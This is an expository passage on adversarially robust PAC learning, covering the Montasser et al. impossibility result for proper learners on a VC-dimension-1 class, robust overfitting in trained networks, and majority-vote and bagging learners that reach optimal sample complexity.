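The smallest case has three readings, 2, 4 and 6, with a radius of 0.5. The class has three classifiers. $A$ gives −1 only at 2.1, $B$ only at 4.2 and $C$ only at 6.3. All correct labels are +1, so a classifier fails at a reading if it gives −1 anywhere within the adversary's reach. Then $A$ fails only at 2, $B$ only at 4 and $C$ only at 6.

An opponent secretly picks two of the three readings. The distribution gives each of the two probability $1/2$ and label +1. Whichever pair the opponent picks, one classifier fails only at the third reading, so it has zero robust risk and the problem is realizable. The learner knows everything about the set-up except the pair, and receives one example.

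Suppose the example is the reading 2. The pair is then {2, 4} or {2, 6}, and both are equally likely if the opponent chose at random.

| Classifier returned | Robust risk if the pair is {2, 4} | Robust risk if the pair is {2, 6} | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ (fails at 2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $B$ (fails at 4) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| $C$ (fails at 6) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The learner should avoid $A$, but it can only guess between $B$ and $C$. The table is the same, with the names exchanged, if the example is 4 or 6. Averaged over the opponent's choice, every proper learner therefore has an expected robust risk of at least $1/4$, so at least one of the three pairs gives it an expected risk that high. A randomized learner does no better, because each outcome of its coin tosses puts it in one of the table's rows.

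The learner already knows that every correct label is +1, so it has nothing to find out about labels. But every classifier it may return fails at one of the three readings, and it does not know which failure is harmless. (A majority vote of $A$, $B$ and $C$ gives +1 everywhere and solves the problem, but the vote is not in the class.)

After $n$ examples, the learner has seen both readings of the pair with probability $1-2^{1-n}$, which is about 97% for $n=6$. Once it has seen both, only one classifier fits the sample. The opponent therefore needs more readings to defeat a learner that has more examples.

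### The general argument

For a learner with $m$ examples, Montasser and colleagues take $3m$ centres with disjoint perturbation sets. They build the classifiers with signatures as before, but keep only those that fail at exactly $m$ of the centres:

$$\mathcal{H}_m=\Big\{h_b \;:\; b\in\{0,1\}^{3m},\ \textstyle\sum_i b_i=m\Big\}.$$

Removing classifiers cannot raise the VC dimension, so it is still 1. For every set $T$ of $2m$ centres, let $\mathcal{D}_T$ be the uniform distribution over $T$, with every centre labelled +1. The classifier that fails at exactly the $m$ centres outside $T$ has zero robust risk. For $m=1$ this is the example with three readings.

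Let the opponent choose $T$ at random. Fix a sample $S$ of $m$ examples, and let $s \le m$ be the number of different centres in it.

1. Every $T$ that contains the $s$ seen centres produces this sample with the same probability, $(1/2m)^m$. Given the sample, the rest of $T$ is therefore a random choice of $2m-s$ centres from the $3m-s$ unseen ones. Each unseen centre belongs to $T$ with probability $(2m-s)/(3m-s)$, which falls as $s$ grows and equals $1/2$ at $s=m$. So the probability is always at least $1/2$.
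2. The learner returns a classifier that fails at $m$ centres. Each of these belongs to $T$ with probability at least $1/2$, because the seen ones certainly do and step 1 covers the unseen ones. On average, at least $m/2$ of the failures lie in $T$.
3. Each centre in $T$ has probability $1/(2m)$, so the expected robust risk is at least $\frac{m}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2m}=\frac14$.
4. This holds for every sample, so it also holds on average over samples. At least one particular $T$ must then give an expected robust risk of at least $1/4$.
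5. For that $T$, let $p$ be the probability that the robust risk exceeds $1/8$. The robust risk is at most $1/8$ otherwise and never more than 1, so $\frac14\le\frac18(1-p)+p$, which gives $p\ge\frac17$.

The result is that for every proper learner $A$ for $\mathcal{H}_m$ there is a robustly realizable distribution $\mathcal{D}$ with

$$\Pr_{S\sim\mathcal{D}^m}\big[R_{\mathcal{U}}(A(S);\mathcal{D})>\tfrac18\big]\ge\tfrac17.$$

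The published proof counts only failures at unseen centres, which is enough for a learner that fits its sample. Step 2 also covers a learner that fails at centres it has seen. The probability rises from $1/7$ to $1/3$ if step 5 uses the fact that a classifier that fails at $m$ centres has a robust risk of at most $1/2$ on $2m$ of them.

With $m=10$ there are 30 centres and 30,045,015 classifiers. After a sample of ten different centres, 184,756 classifiers still have no robust error on the sample. RERM may return any of them, but only one has zero robust risk. Picking one of them at random gives an expected robust risk of $1/4$.

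This argument has the same structure as the proof that no learner can learn a class of infinite VC dimension, and the numbers $1/4$, $1/8$ and $1/7$ appear in both. But in that proof the learner had to guess the labels of unseen points, so letting it return a predictor outside the class would not have helped. Here the labels are known, and the only difficulty is that the learner must return a member of $\mathcal{H}_m$.

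The construction needs large perturbation sets. Each classifier that fails at a centre has its own signature point near that centre, so each centre has $\binom{3m-1}{m-1}$ signature points. This number is 10,015,005 for $m=10$ and is always below $2^{2.76m}$. So if perturbation sets may have $k$ points, there is a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can robustly learn from fewer than about $0.36\log_2 k$ examples. Montasser and colleagues conclude that the sample size for proper learning must sometimes include a factor of $\log k$, regardless of the VC dimension. The counting argument for finite perturbation sets showed that RERM can learn from a number of examples proportional to $d\log k$, so the dependence on $k$ is right up to a constant.

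For the CIFAR10 images with changes of up to 8 steps per colour value, $\log_2 k$ is about 12,600. This leaves enough room around the images to build a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly from 4,500 examples. The class is artificial, but the calculation shows that finite precision does not make the problem small.

### One class that defeats every sample size

So far the class depends on $m$, and each $\mathcal{H}_m$ on its own is learnable. It has finitely many members, so its robust loss class has finite VC dimension and RERM succeeds with enough examples. A class that is not properly learnable at all has to combine $\mathcal{H}_1,\mathcal{H}_2,\mathcal{H}_3,\dots$

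Simply pooling the classifiers would not work. The members of $\mathcal{H}_2$ give −1 only near their own centres, so they give +1 throughout the perturbation sets of the centres of $\mathcal{H}_1$. A learner that sees an example from the first group could return any member of $\mathcal{H}_2$ and make no robust errors. Montasser and colleagues close this loophole by making every classifier fail at all the centres of the other groups. Let $X_m$ be the set of $3m$ centres for $\mathcal{H}_m$. On the number line, the first groups could be

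$$X_1=\{2,4,6\},\quad X_2=\{8,10,\dots,18\},\quad X_3=\{20,22,\dots,36\}.$$

For $h_b$ in $\mathcal{H}_m$ with signature $Z_b$, the points labeled −1 are now

$$\{x : h_b(x)=-1\} \;=\; Z_b\,\cup\,\bigcup_{j\ne m}X_j.$$

The combined class $\mathcal{H}$ consists of all these classifiers for all $m$. They now share many points labeled −1, so the earlier argument for disjoint marked sets no longer applies. We have to check the VC dimension again, and three facts are enough to do so.

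- A centre in $X_m$ gets +1 from every classifier in $\mathcal{H}_m$ and −1 from every classifier in the other groups.
- A signature point gets −1 from the one classifier it belongs to and +1 from all the others.
- Every other point always gets +1.

| The two points | Missing pattern | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| one is neither a centre nor a signature point | both patterns with −1 there | it always gets +1 |
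| two centres of the same group | both mixed patterns | every classifier gives them the same label |
| centres of two different groups | (+1, +1) | the classifier would have to belong to both groups |
| two signature points of the same classifier | both mixed patterns | every classifier gives them the same label |
| signature points of two different classifiers | (−1, −1) | each gets −1 only from its own classifier |
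| a centre, and a signature point of another group | +1 at the centre with −1 at the signature point | the first label needs a classifier from the centre's group, the second one from the other group |
| a centre, and a signature point of the same group | (−1, −1) | the first label needs a classifier from outside the group, the second one from inside it |

The last row includes a centre paired with a signature point from its own perturbation set, such as 2 and a point just above it. Such a pair gets three of the four patterns needed for shattering. The classifier with that signature point gives (+1, −1), other members of its group give (+1, +1), and classifiers from other groups give (−1, +1). The lists of cases in the 2019 paper and in Montasser's dissertation both appear to omit this row, but the result still holds because no classifier gives (−1, −1). No pair has all four patterns, so the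 combined class has VC dimension 1.

For any proper learner for $\mathcal{H}$ and any sample size $m$, the opponent can use the distributions $\mathcal{D}_T$ on the centres of $X_m$. A classifier from another group fails at every one of these centres and has robust risk 1, so returning one can't help the learner. If the learner returns a member of $\mathcal{H}_m$, the averaging argument applies as before. Hence, on some realizable distribution, the robust risk again exceeds $1/8$ with probability at least $1/7$. No sample size gives the robust PAC guarantee at $\varepsilon=1/8$ and $\delta=1/10$, so the sample complexity of proper learning is infinite. The agnostic guarantee must also hold for these distributions, so proper learners can't achieve it either.

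### What the order of the quantifiers allows

The theorem has the form

$$\forall A \text{ proper}\;\; \forall m\;\; \exists\,\mathcal{D}\text{ realizable}:\;\; \Pr_{S\sim\mathcal{D}^m}\big[R_{\mathcal{U}}(A(S);\mathcal{D})>\tfrac18\big]\ge\tfrac17.$$

The bad distribution is chosen after the sample size $m$, so it may change as $m$ grows. The theorem does not give a single distribution that defeats a learner at all sample sizes, and none of the distributions in the proof does so. Under $\mathcal{D}_T$, once the sample contains all $2m$ centres of $T$, exactly one classifier in the combined class has no robust errors on the sample, and it has zero robust risk. By a union bound, all the centres have appeared with probability at least $1-\delta$ after $2m\ln(2m/\delta)$ examples.

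| Sample size $m$ that the distribution defeats | Centres with positive probability | Examples after which RERM has robust risk 0 with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 120 |
| 100 | 200 | 1,659 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 21,194 |

A learner with 120 examples handles the distribution in the first row, but then the opponent moves to a larger group of centres.

We can say more. For this class, a single proper learner eventually succeeds on every realizable distribution. Each $\mathcal{H}_m$ is finite, so we can arrange all the classifiers in one list. The learner returns the first classifier on the list that has no robust errors on the sample. Suppose the first one with zero robust risk stands at position $N$. The learner never goes past it. A given earlier classifier with robust risk above $\varepsilon$ survives $n$ examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n\le e^{-\varepsilon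 n}$, and there are fewer than $N$ of them, so

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples are enough. The catch is that $N$ depends on the distribution, which the learner does not know. It will succeed at some point but has no way to calculate in advance when that will be. PAC learning asks for a number that works for all distributions at once, and for proper learners no such number exists.

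Montasser and colleagues introduce the theorem in stronger-sounding terms, saying that proper learners do not ensure low robust risk "even with an unbounded number of samples". This is correct if it means that no finite sample size, however large, comes with a guarantee for every distribution, which is what they prove. If it meant that proper learners fail on one fixed distribution even as the sample grows without limit, it would be false for their class, by the list argument.

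*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) studies a different kind of robustness, in which an adversary corrupts part of the training data. It gives the example of the class of classifiers that mark exactly one of $k$ points, which also has VC dimension 1. For this class, no learner that returns a member of the class, or a random choice among members, can achieve the best error guarantees, even with unlimited examples from a fixed distribution. More data can't undo the corruption, because the adversary corrupts part of the new data too. In the problem with perturbed test points, the training examples are clean, and each new one can rule out more classifiers.

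### Robust overfitting in trained networks

Neural networks trained against perturbations show a large gap between robust performance on the training sample and on new data. The best-known form of this gap is robust overfitting. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained networks adversarially and tracked the robust error on test images throughout training. In their main illustration, the adversary could change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255 and used ten gradient steps to search for a bad perturbation. They reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, after 100 and again after 150 passes through the training data.

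Shortly after the first reduction, the robust test error fell to 43.2%. Over roughly a hundred further passes through the training sample, it rose to 51.4%, even though the robust loss on that sample kept falling substantially. Rice and colleagues contrast this with ordinary deep learning, where networks can often fit the training data completely without much harm to their test performance.

Robust overfitting is evidence against minimizing robust errors on the sample to the end, but it gives little evidence about whether the learner has to leave the class. The network with 43.2% error has the same architecture as the one with 51.4%, so both belong to the same hypothesis class, and a proper learner that stopped at the right moment would have returned the better one. In the counterexample, a learner also reduces its robust errors on the sample and fails robustly elsewhere, but no rule for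 choosing a member of the class helps, including early stopping.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes robust overfitting as a central failure mode of adversarial training, and reports that early stopping and averaging the weights during training help only partly. Robust overfitting also depends on the adversary's strength. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), the gap between robust accuracy on the CIFAR10 training and test images widens late in training, clearly when the adversary may change colour values by 8 steps and much less when it may change them by 2. This would fit an explanation based on richer loss patterns, since larger perturbation sets allow more of them. But researchers have also proposed explanations based on noisy labels, memorisation of individual examples and features shared by several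 categories, and these results do not show which explanation is right.

### When the data themselves demand more examples

Another explanation is that robust learning needs more data, whatever the learner does. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for their mixtures of two Gaussian distributions in $q$ dimensions. Ordinary learning needs only a constant number of examples there, while robust learning needs at least on the order of $\sqrt q/\log q$, for every training algorithm and every family of models.

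A simple averaging rule shows where the $\sqrt q$ comes from. Suppose positive examples scatter around an unknown point $\theta$ and negative ones around $-\theta$, where each of the $q$ coordinates of $\theta$ is +1 or −1. Each coordinate of an example has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The learner computes the average $w$ of $y_ix_i$ over its $n$ examples and classifies a new point $x$ by the sign of $w\cdot x$. Take $q=10{,}000$ and $\sigma=5$, so that a single coordinate gives almost no information about the label.

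With one example, the score $y\,(w\cdot x)$ of a new point has a mean of about 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the sign is almost always right. An adversary that can change every coordinate by up to 0.5 can lower the score by $0.5\sum_j|w_j|$. Most of each $|w_j|$ is noise from the single training example, and the sum is about 40,700. The adversary can therefore lower the score by about 20,300, which makes the classifier wrong on nearly every point. With 25 examples, the noise in $w$ is five times smaller. The adversary can then lower the score by only about 5,800, which leaves a mean of about 4,200 with a standard deviation of about 710, so the classifier is almost always robustly right.

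To be robust, the rule needs enough examples to bring the noise in each coordinate, $\sigma/\sqrt n$, down to about the size of the signal, so $n$ has to grow like $\sigma^2$. The ordinary problem needs only one example as long as $\sigma^2$ stays below a constant times $\sqrt q$. At that limit, the robust problem needs on the order of $\sqrt q$ examples. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues means that no method can do much better.

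The two negative results differ in almost every respect:

| | Class of VC dimension 1 | Mixture of two Gaussians |
|---|---|---|
| Learners it applies to | proper learners only | all learners |
| Distribution | changes with the sample size | comes from one fixed family |
| Examples needed | no bound covers all distributions | at least of order $\sqrt q/\log q$ |
| What the learner lacks | knowledge of where it may safely fail | a precise estimate of $\theta$ |

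A vote of several classifiers can get around the first obstacle but not the second, a shortage of data. If that shortage were the main cause of the gap in trained networks, improper learning would not remove the gap. How much extra data a robust learner needs also depends on how well separated the classes are. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) shows that the bound does not depend on the dimension when a linear rule separates the two classes by a margin somewhat larger than the adversary's radius.

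### How large the gap is now

The gap between accuracy on clean and on perturbed test images is different from the gap between robust accuracy on training and on test images. Only the second measures how well robustness generalizes from the sample, and *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) defines the robust generalization gap this way. Many headline figures concern the first. In *Generalist++* (2025), plain adversarial training of ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, gives 84.32% accuracy on clean CIFAR10 test images. This falls to 48.29% against a 20-step gradient attack and to 44.37% against AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares many published robust models at the same radius of 8 steps, reports clean accuracies from 82% to 94% and robust accuracies under AutoAttack from 27% to 64%.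 These numbers show that robust classification of CIFAR10 is far from solved, but they don't measure overfitting, because they would be the same if the networks did equally badly on perturbed training images.

*Concave Certificates* (2026) measured the training–test gap directly in convolutional networks trained adversarially on 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, with ten runs for each strength of the adversary. The gap did not grow sharply when the networks became deeper or wider, and it was larger for inputs with 196 values than for inputs with 3,136. We would expect neither finding if the gap simply grew with the size of the class or the number of dimensions. But 1,000 images of digits are a small and easy test, and the coordinates of an enlarged image are far from independent, so the results do not contradict the Gaussian bound.

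No one has shown that the impossibility theorem explains the gap in trained networks. That would first require showing that some realistic class of networks has no good proper robust learner. Montasser and colleagues left this question open in 2019, both for the functions that a given architecture can represent and for those it can represent with bounded weights. No natural class of neural networks is known to require an improper learner. The impossibility theorem in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) also uses a class constructed for the proof.

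For neural networks, whether a learner counts as proper depends on which class of networks is considered. A majority vote of ten networks lies outside the class defined by their architecture, but a larger network can compute the same vote, and in the larger class it counts as proper. Larger networks usually reach higher robust accuracy under the same training procedure, which is consistent with the idea that small classes lack the right classifier, but also with several other explanations. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing the idea more directly by training networks adversarially on different subsamples, combining their predictions, and checking whether robust overfitting becomes weaker. They leave the outcome open.

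## How a majority vote learns the same class

The majority vote of the three classifiers from the example with three readings looks like this:

| Point | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 4.2 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 6.3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| any other point | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The majority vote, which is not in the class, has no robust error on any of the readings. Each member errs near one reading, but no two members err at the same point, and a vote errs at a point only if at least half of the voters err there.

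Letting the whole class vote does not work for every problem. For example, the majority vote of all cut-offs between 0 and 10 is the cut-off at 5, whatever the data are. The voters have to fit the data, so the learners in this section run RERM many times on different parts of the sample and combine the results.

Running ordinary ERM on each part of the sample would not be enough. Every member of $\mathcal{H}_m$, the class on which proper learners fail with $m$ examples, labels every centre +1, so ERM may return the same member each time. The majority vote is then no better than that member.

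### Swapping the worst case and the average

Suppose five RERMs, trained on different samples, all fail near the reading 2. The first gives −1 at 2.01, the second at 2.02, and so on up to 2.05. Each has robust loss 1 at this reading, so their average robust loss is also 1. But at most one of the five is wrong at any point the adversary can choose, so the majority vote is right throughout the interval.

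Montasser turns this observation into a general argument. Let $f_S$ be the classifier that RERM returns on a sample $S$ of $n$ examples, and compare two quantities:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\sup_{z\in\mathcal{U}(x)}\mathbb{1}[f_S(z)\ne y]\Big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{z\in\mathcal{U}(x)}\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathbb{1}[f_S(z)\ne y]\Big].$$

The first quantity is the expected robust risk of a single robust empirical risk minimizer (RERM), where the adversary picks $z$ after seeing the trained classifier. In the second, the adversary must pick $z$ before the learner draws its sample. For the class that no proper learner can learn robustly, at every sample size the first quantity is at least 1/4 on some distribution. In the realizable setting, the second is at most of order $(d/n)\log(n/d)$ for every class of VC dimension $d$ and every perturbation map. The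 proof of this upper bound reduces the problem to ordinary learning.

1. For each $x$, let $\varphi(x)$ be the point of $\mathcal{U}(x)$ at which $f_S$ is wrong most often when $S$ is random. (If no point attains the maximum, one that comes close will do.) The map $\varphi$ depends on the distribution and on how RERM breaks ties, but not on any particular sample.
2. Replace each classifier $h$ by the classifier $x\mapsto h(\varphi(x))$. Its labels on $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the labels of $h$ on $\varphi(x_1),\dots,\varphi(x_n)$. The new class therefore produces no more patterns than $\mathcal{H}$ can, and its VC dimension is at most $d$.
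3. In the realizable setting, $f_S$ has no robust errors on $S$. It is therefore right at $\varphi(x_i)$ for every training example, so $x\mapsto f_S(\varphi(x))$ is a member of the new class that fits the sample in the ordinary sense.
4. By ordinary VC theory, the expected risk of a classifier that fits its sample is at most of order $(d/n)\log(n/d)$. Averaging first over samples and then over test examples gives the same result as the reverse order, so this expected risk equals the second quantity.

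Step 1 of the argument fails for a single RERM. The adversary picks $z$ after seeing $f_S$, so each classifier $h$ has its own map $\varphi_h$. The classifiers $x\mapsto h(\varphi_h(x))$ can then produce all $2^n$ patterns, as they do in the construction with signatures.

If a majority vote of the classifiers $f_S$ over all possible samples $S$ errs at some point in $\mathcal{U}(x)$, then at least half of the classifiers are wrong at that point. The robust risk of this idealised vote is therefore at most twice the second quantity.

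### The improper learner of 2019

Montasser and colleagues present a learner in the same paper as the impossibility theorem, and it succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation map. In the realizable setting, the learner works in four steps.

1. They run RERM on every group of $k$ training examples, where $k$ is of order $d$. This gives a finite pool of classifiers.
2. They enlarge the sample by adding every perturbation of every training point, with the label of the original point. The enlarged set may be infinite. But if exactly the same pool members err at two of its points, one of the two is redundant, so a finite list of points is enough.
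3. They apply boosting to this list. Boosting builds a vote in rounds, and each round puts more weight on points that the earlier voters got wrong. Every round needs a classifier with weighted error below 1/3. The pool always contains one, because by ordinary PAC theory some $k$ listed points are informative enough that every member of $\mathcal{H}$ that fits them has weighted error below 1/3. These points are perturbations of at most $k$ training examples, and RERM on a group that contains those examples fits all of them.
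4. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the voters are right at every listed point. The learner then thins the vote out to about $d^*$ voters that still have a majority for the right label everywhere on the list. Here $d^*$ is the dual VC dimension, the largest number of classifiers on which the points produce every pattern of labels.

The final vote has no robust errors on the sample, and the learner can reconstruct it from the $K$ examples used to train its voters, where $K$ is of order $d\cdot d^*$. This reconstruction, called sample compression, matters because a single RERM also has no robust errors on the sample, so their absence alone proves little.

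The other $n-K$ examples then serve as a test. A fixed classifier with robust risk above $\varepsilon$ makes no robust errors on them with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{n-K}$. There are at most $n^K$ ways to pick the $K$ examples in order, so the probability that any bad vote passes is at most $n^K e^{-\varepsilon(n-K)}$. Requiring this to be at most $\delta$ gives a sufficient sample size of order

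$$\frac{d\,d^*}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{d\,d^*}{\varepsilon}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

The robust loss class appears nowhere in this argument, so it doesn't matter that its VC dimension may be infinite.

For $d=1$, the dual VC dimension $d^*$ is at most 3, so the 2019 bound was already within a logarithmic factor of the ordinary rate for the class that no proper learner can learn. The bound is much worse for larger $d$, because $d^*$ can be as large as $2^{d+1}-1$, which is 2,097,151 for $d=20$.

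Several years of work did not remove this exponential dependence. In *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (2022), Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro achieved an error linear in $d$, but their learner also receives the unlabeled test points, and they compare it with a more restrictive benchmark. Their *Adversarially Robust Learning* (2022) showed that the 2019 learner is not optimal, presented one that is, and conjectured that the complexity measure behind the optimal learner is never much larger than the VC dimension, whatever the perturbation map. In February 2025, *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* still described the best known sample bounds as exponential in the VC dimension.

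### Bagging robust empirical risk minimizers

The idealised vote averages over many independent samples, but a learner has only one. It could split that sample into about $d^*$ separate parts, run RERM on each and take a majority vote of the results. That would multiply the number of examples needed by $d^*$ and give much the same bound as in 2019.

Montasser instead reuses the examples through bagging, which Larsen had shown to be optimal for ordinary learning. The learner has $n$ examples in a fixed order and repeats the following steps.

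1. Pick a number $t$ at random from $n/4$ to $n-1$.
2. Draw $t$ examples with replacement from the first $t$ examples of the sample.
3. Run RERM on the drawn examples.

The number of repetitions is of order $d^*+\log(1/\delta)$, and the learner returns the majority vote of the resulting classifiers. On every robustly realizable distribution, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the vote satisfies

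$$R_{\mathcal{U}}(\text{vote};\mathcal{D})\le C\,\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

for a constant $C$ that depends on nothing else. The dual VC dimension now affects only the number of RERM runs, and the number of examples grows in proportion to $d$. The theorem allows any perturbation map and any fixed rule for breaking ties between equally good members of the class. It therefore covers the tie-breaking rules that make a single RERM fail.

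The proof uses a leave-one-out test, which removes one of $n$ examples at a time, trains on the rest and tests on the removed example. Each removed example is drawn independently from the same distribution as the rest, just as a new example would be. So if the learner makes $q$ mistakes across the $n$ tests, the expected value of $q/n$ equals the learner's expected robust risk when trained on $n-1$ examples. The proof therefore only needs to show that $q$ is at most of order $d$ for every $n$.

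To bound $q$, we draw $n-1$ examples with replacement from all $n$ and consider one example $(x_i,y_i)$. If the draw contains it, RERM returns a classifier that is right throughout $\mathcal{U}(x_i)$, so only draws that miss the example can lead to errors there. At least $1/e$ of the draws, about 37%, miss it. If the majority vote of the classifiers from these draws is wrong at some point of $\mathcal{U}(x_i)$, then at least half of them are wrong at that point, so at least 18% of all draws give a classifier that is wrong there.

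The argument with the fixed map $\varphi$, applied to the $n$ examples as if they were the whole distribution, shows that this can happen for only a few of them, on the order of $d\log(n/d)$ with the ordinary bound from step 4. Montasser removes the logarithm by using a sharper ordinary bound on the average *square* of the share of wrong classifiers. That bound comes from work on votes of three classifiers by Aden-Ali and colleagues in 2024 and by Rawal and Zhivotovskiy in 2026.

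### A vote over all subsets of the sample

Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner forms each training set by tossing a coin for every example and keeping the example if the coin lands heads, a method they call binomial bagging. The exact version runs RERM on each of the $2^n$ subsets $A$ of the sample to get a classifier $h_A$, then returns the majority vote of these classifiers. They prove in their main lemma that on every robustly realizable sample, the leave-one-out test produces at most $60d$ robust mistakes, whatever the sample size. The expected robust risk after $n$ examples is therefore at most $60d/(n+1)$.

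A shorter argument for the classes $\mathcal{H}_m$ shows how such a bound can arise and gives a smaller number. All correct labels are +1. Suppose that the vote trained without the $i$-th example gives −1 at some point $z_i$ in $\mathcal{U}(x_i)$. Only one classifier $g$ in the class gives −1 there, so RERM must return $g$ for at least half of the subsets without the $i$-th example, which is at least a quarter of all $2^n$ subsets. At most four classifiers can each be returned for at least a quarter of the subsets, so at most four cause all the mistakes.

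If one such classifier $g$ causes $r$ of the mistakes, RERM never returns $g$ on a subset that contains any of these $r$ examples, because $g$ makes a robust error on each of them and some other member of the class makes none on the whole sample. A fraction $2^{-r}$ of the subsets avoids all $r$ examples. This fraction must be at least 1/4, so $r$ is at most 2. Four classifiers with at most two mistakes each cause at most 8 mistakes.

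With 1,000 examples, every proper learner has an expected robust risk of at least 25% on one of the distributions that the opponent can choose for $\mathcal{H}_{1000}$. The majority vote has an expected robust risk of at most $8/1001$, or about 0.8%, on all of them. The result is the same for the combined class on which proper learners fail at every sample size, because on these distributions every nonempty subset makes RERM return a member of $\mathcal{H}_{1000}$, and the one empty subset cannot change the outcome of the vote.

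In a general class, many classifiers may err at the same $z_i$, so we can't count individual classifiers. Hanneke and Shaeiri count error patterns instead. Suppose the leave-one-out test produces $q$ mistakes.

1. For each mistake, fix one witness, a point $z_i\in\mathcal{U}(x_i)$ at which the vote trained without the $i$-th example is wrong. The witness depends on the vote as a whole but not on any single subset $A$.

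2. For each witness, at least half of the subsets without the $i$-th example give a classifier that is wrong there. These are at least a quarter of all subsets. On average over all subsets, $h_A$ is therefore wrong at $q/4$ witnesses or more.

3. At least 1/16 of all subsets give a classifier that is wrong at $q/5$ witnesses or more. If fewer did, the average would be below
$$\tfrac{1}{16}\cdot q+\tfrac{15}{16}\cdot\tfrac{q}{5}=\tfrac{q}{4}.$$

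4. The witnesses are $q$ fixed points with fixed correct labels. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the members of $\mathcal{H}$ produce at most
$$M=\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{q}{j}$$
patterns of right and wrong answers on them. At least one pattern with $q/5$ errors or more therefore comes from a share of at least $1/(16M)$ of all subsets.

5. If a subset contains the $i$-th example, $h_A$ is right on all of $\mathcal{U}(x_i)$ and in particular at $z_i$. A subset that produces the pattern from step 4 must therefore omit every example at whose witness the pattern has an error. There are at least $q/5$ such examples, so at most a share $2^{-q/5}$ of the subsets can do this.

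Comparing the two shares gives

$$2^{q/5}\le 16\,M.$$

The left side grows exponentially in $q$ and the right side only polynomially, so $q$ cannot be large. If $d=1$ and there were 100 mistakes, the class would produce at most 101 patterns on the witnesses, so some pattern with at least 20 errors would come from at least one in 1,616 subsets. But only one subset in 1,048,576 omits 20 given examples. For general $d$, the inequality fails for all $q \ge 60d$. For $d=1$, using the exact value $M=1+q$ lowers the limit to 48 mistakes.

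The ordinary VC dimension is enough because step 1 fixes one witness per example. The proof then needs only the labels at these $q$ points, however large the perturbation sets are, and the VC dimension limits the number of label patterns on any $q$ points. The proof with two samples had no such fixed witnesses, because the relevant point could differ from one classifier to the next.

Hanneke and Shaeiri also sketch an information-theoretic proof. An error at $z_i$ reveals that the subset omitted the $i$-th example. If many witnesses had errors in a quarter of all subsets, the pattern of errors would reveal a lot about the random subset. But a class of VC dimension $d$ has too few patterns on the witnesses to carry that much information.

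### From the average to a guarantee

A learner with an expected robust risk of $60d/(n+1)$ could still have a much larger risk on a few unlucky samples. Markov's inequality gives a guarantee that holds with probability $1-\delta$, but it divides the bound by $\delta$. Both 2026 papers replace this factor of $1/\delta$ with a much smaller added $\ln(1/\delta)$ term, using a technique that Aden-Ali and colleagues published in 2023.

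In Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, the learner builds one vote from the first $t$ examples for each $t$ from about $n/4$ to $n-1$, then takes a majority of these votes. If the final majority is wrong at some point of $\mathcal{U}(x)$, at least half of the separate votes are wrong there. The robust risk of the final majority is therefore at most twice the average robust risk of the separate votes.

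This average is easier to control than the risk of a single vote, because example $t+1$ is a fresh test for the vote built from the first $t$ examples. A run of such tests rarely gives a misleading total. The leave-one-out bound limits how many of them the votes can fail, since shuffling the first $t+1$ examples makes each of them equally likely to be the one left for the test. The resulting sample complexity in the realizable setting is

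$$O\!\left(\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

This matches the lower bound from ordinary learning up to a constant factor, so no learner can do better for every perturbation map. When the adversary cannot move any point, the argument also gives a short proof of the optimal rate for ordinary learning. Voting reduces the number of examples needed by at most a logarithmic factor compared with ERM in ordinary learning, but in robust learning it makes that number finite instead of infinite for some classes.

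### When no classifier is perfect

In the agnostic setting, RERM may make errors even on its own training examples, so keeping an example no longer guarantees the right label at its witness, and step 5 of the proof fails. Hanneke and Shaeiri also find a simple majority too crude, because it discards how close the vote was. They instead give each point a score, the share of subsets whose RERM labels it +1, and use the data to choose how high the score must be for a label of +1.

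The learner divides its $n$ examples into thirds. For every $t$ from $n/3$ up to just below $2n/3$, it computes scores from the first $t$ examples, and then it averages these scores over $t$. It picks the threshold with the fewest robust errors on the last third.

Choosing this threshold is an ordinary learning problem. The vote has no robust error on an example with label +1 if the lowest score in $\mathcal{U}(x)$ reaches the threshold, and none on an example with label −1 if the highest score stays below it. Whether a threshold is right for an example thus depends on one number, so the learner only has to fit a cut-off on a line.

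The scores need a new leave-one-out argument. For a random subset of the examples, we count the errors its RERM makes at the witnesses, separately for examples inside and outside the subset.

- On the kept examples, RERM makes no more robust errors than any other member of $\mathcal{H}$ does, including the best one for the full sample.
- The difference between the errors on omitted and on kept examples is a sum in which each error counts as +1 or −1 by the toss of a coin. Since the witnesses are fixed points, the VC dimension limits the expected size of this sum to order $\sqrt{dn}$, even for the worst classifier in $\mathcal{H}$.

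A term that grows like $\sqrt{dn}$ would make the bound too loose when the best classifier has few errors. The proof avoids this term by ignoring the first $\alpha$ units of loss on every example, where $\alpha$ is small. The remaining excess is of order $d/\alpha$, which does not grow with $n$. The learner does not require a value for $\alpha$, which is used only in the proof.

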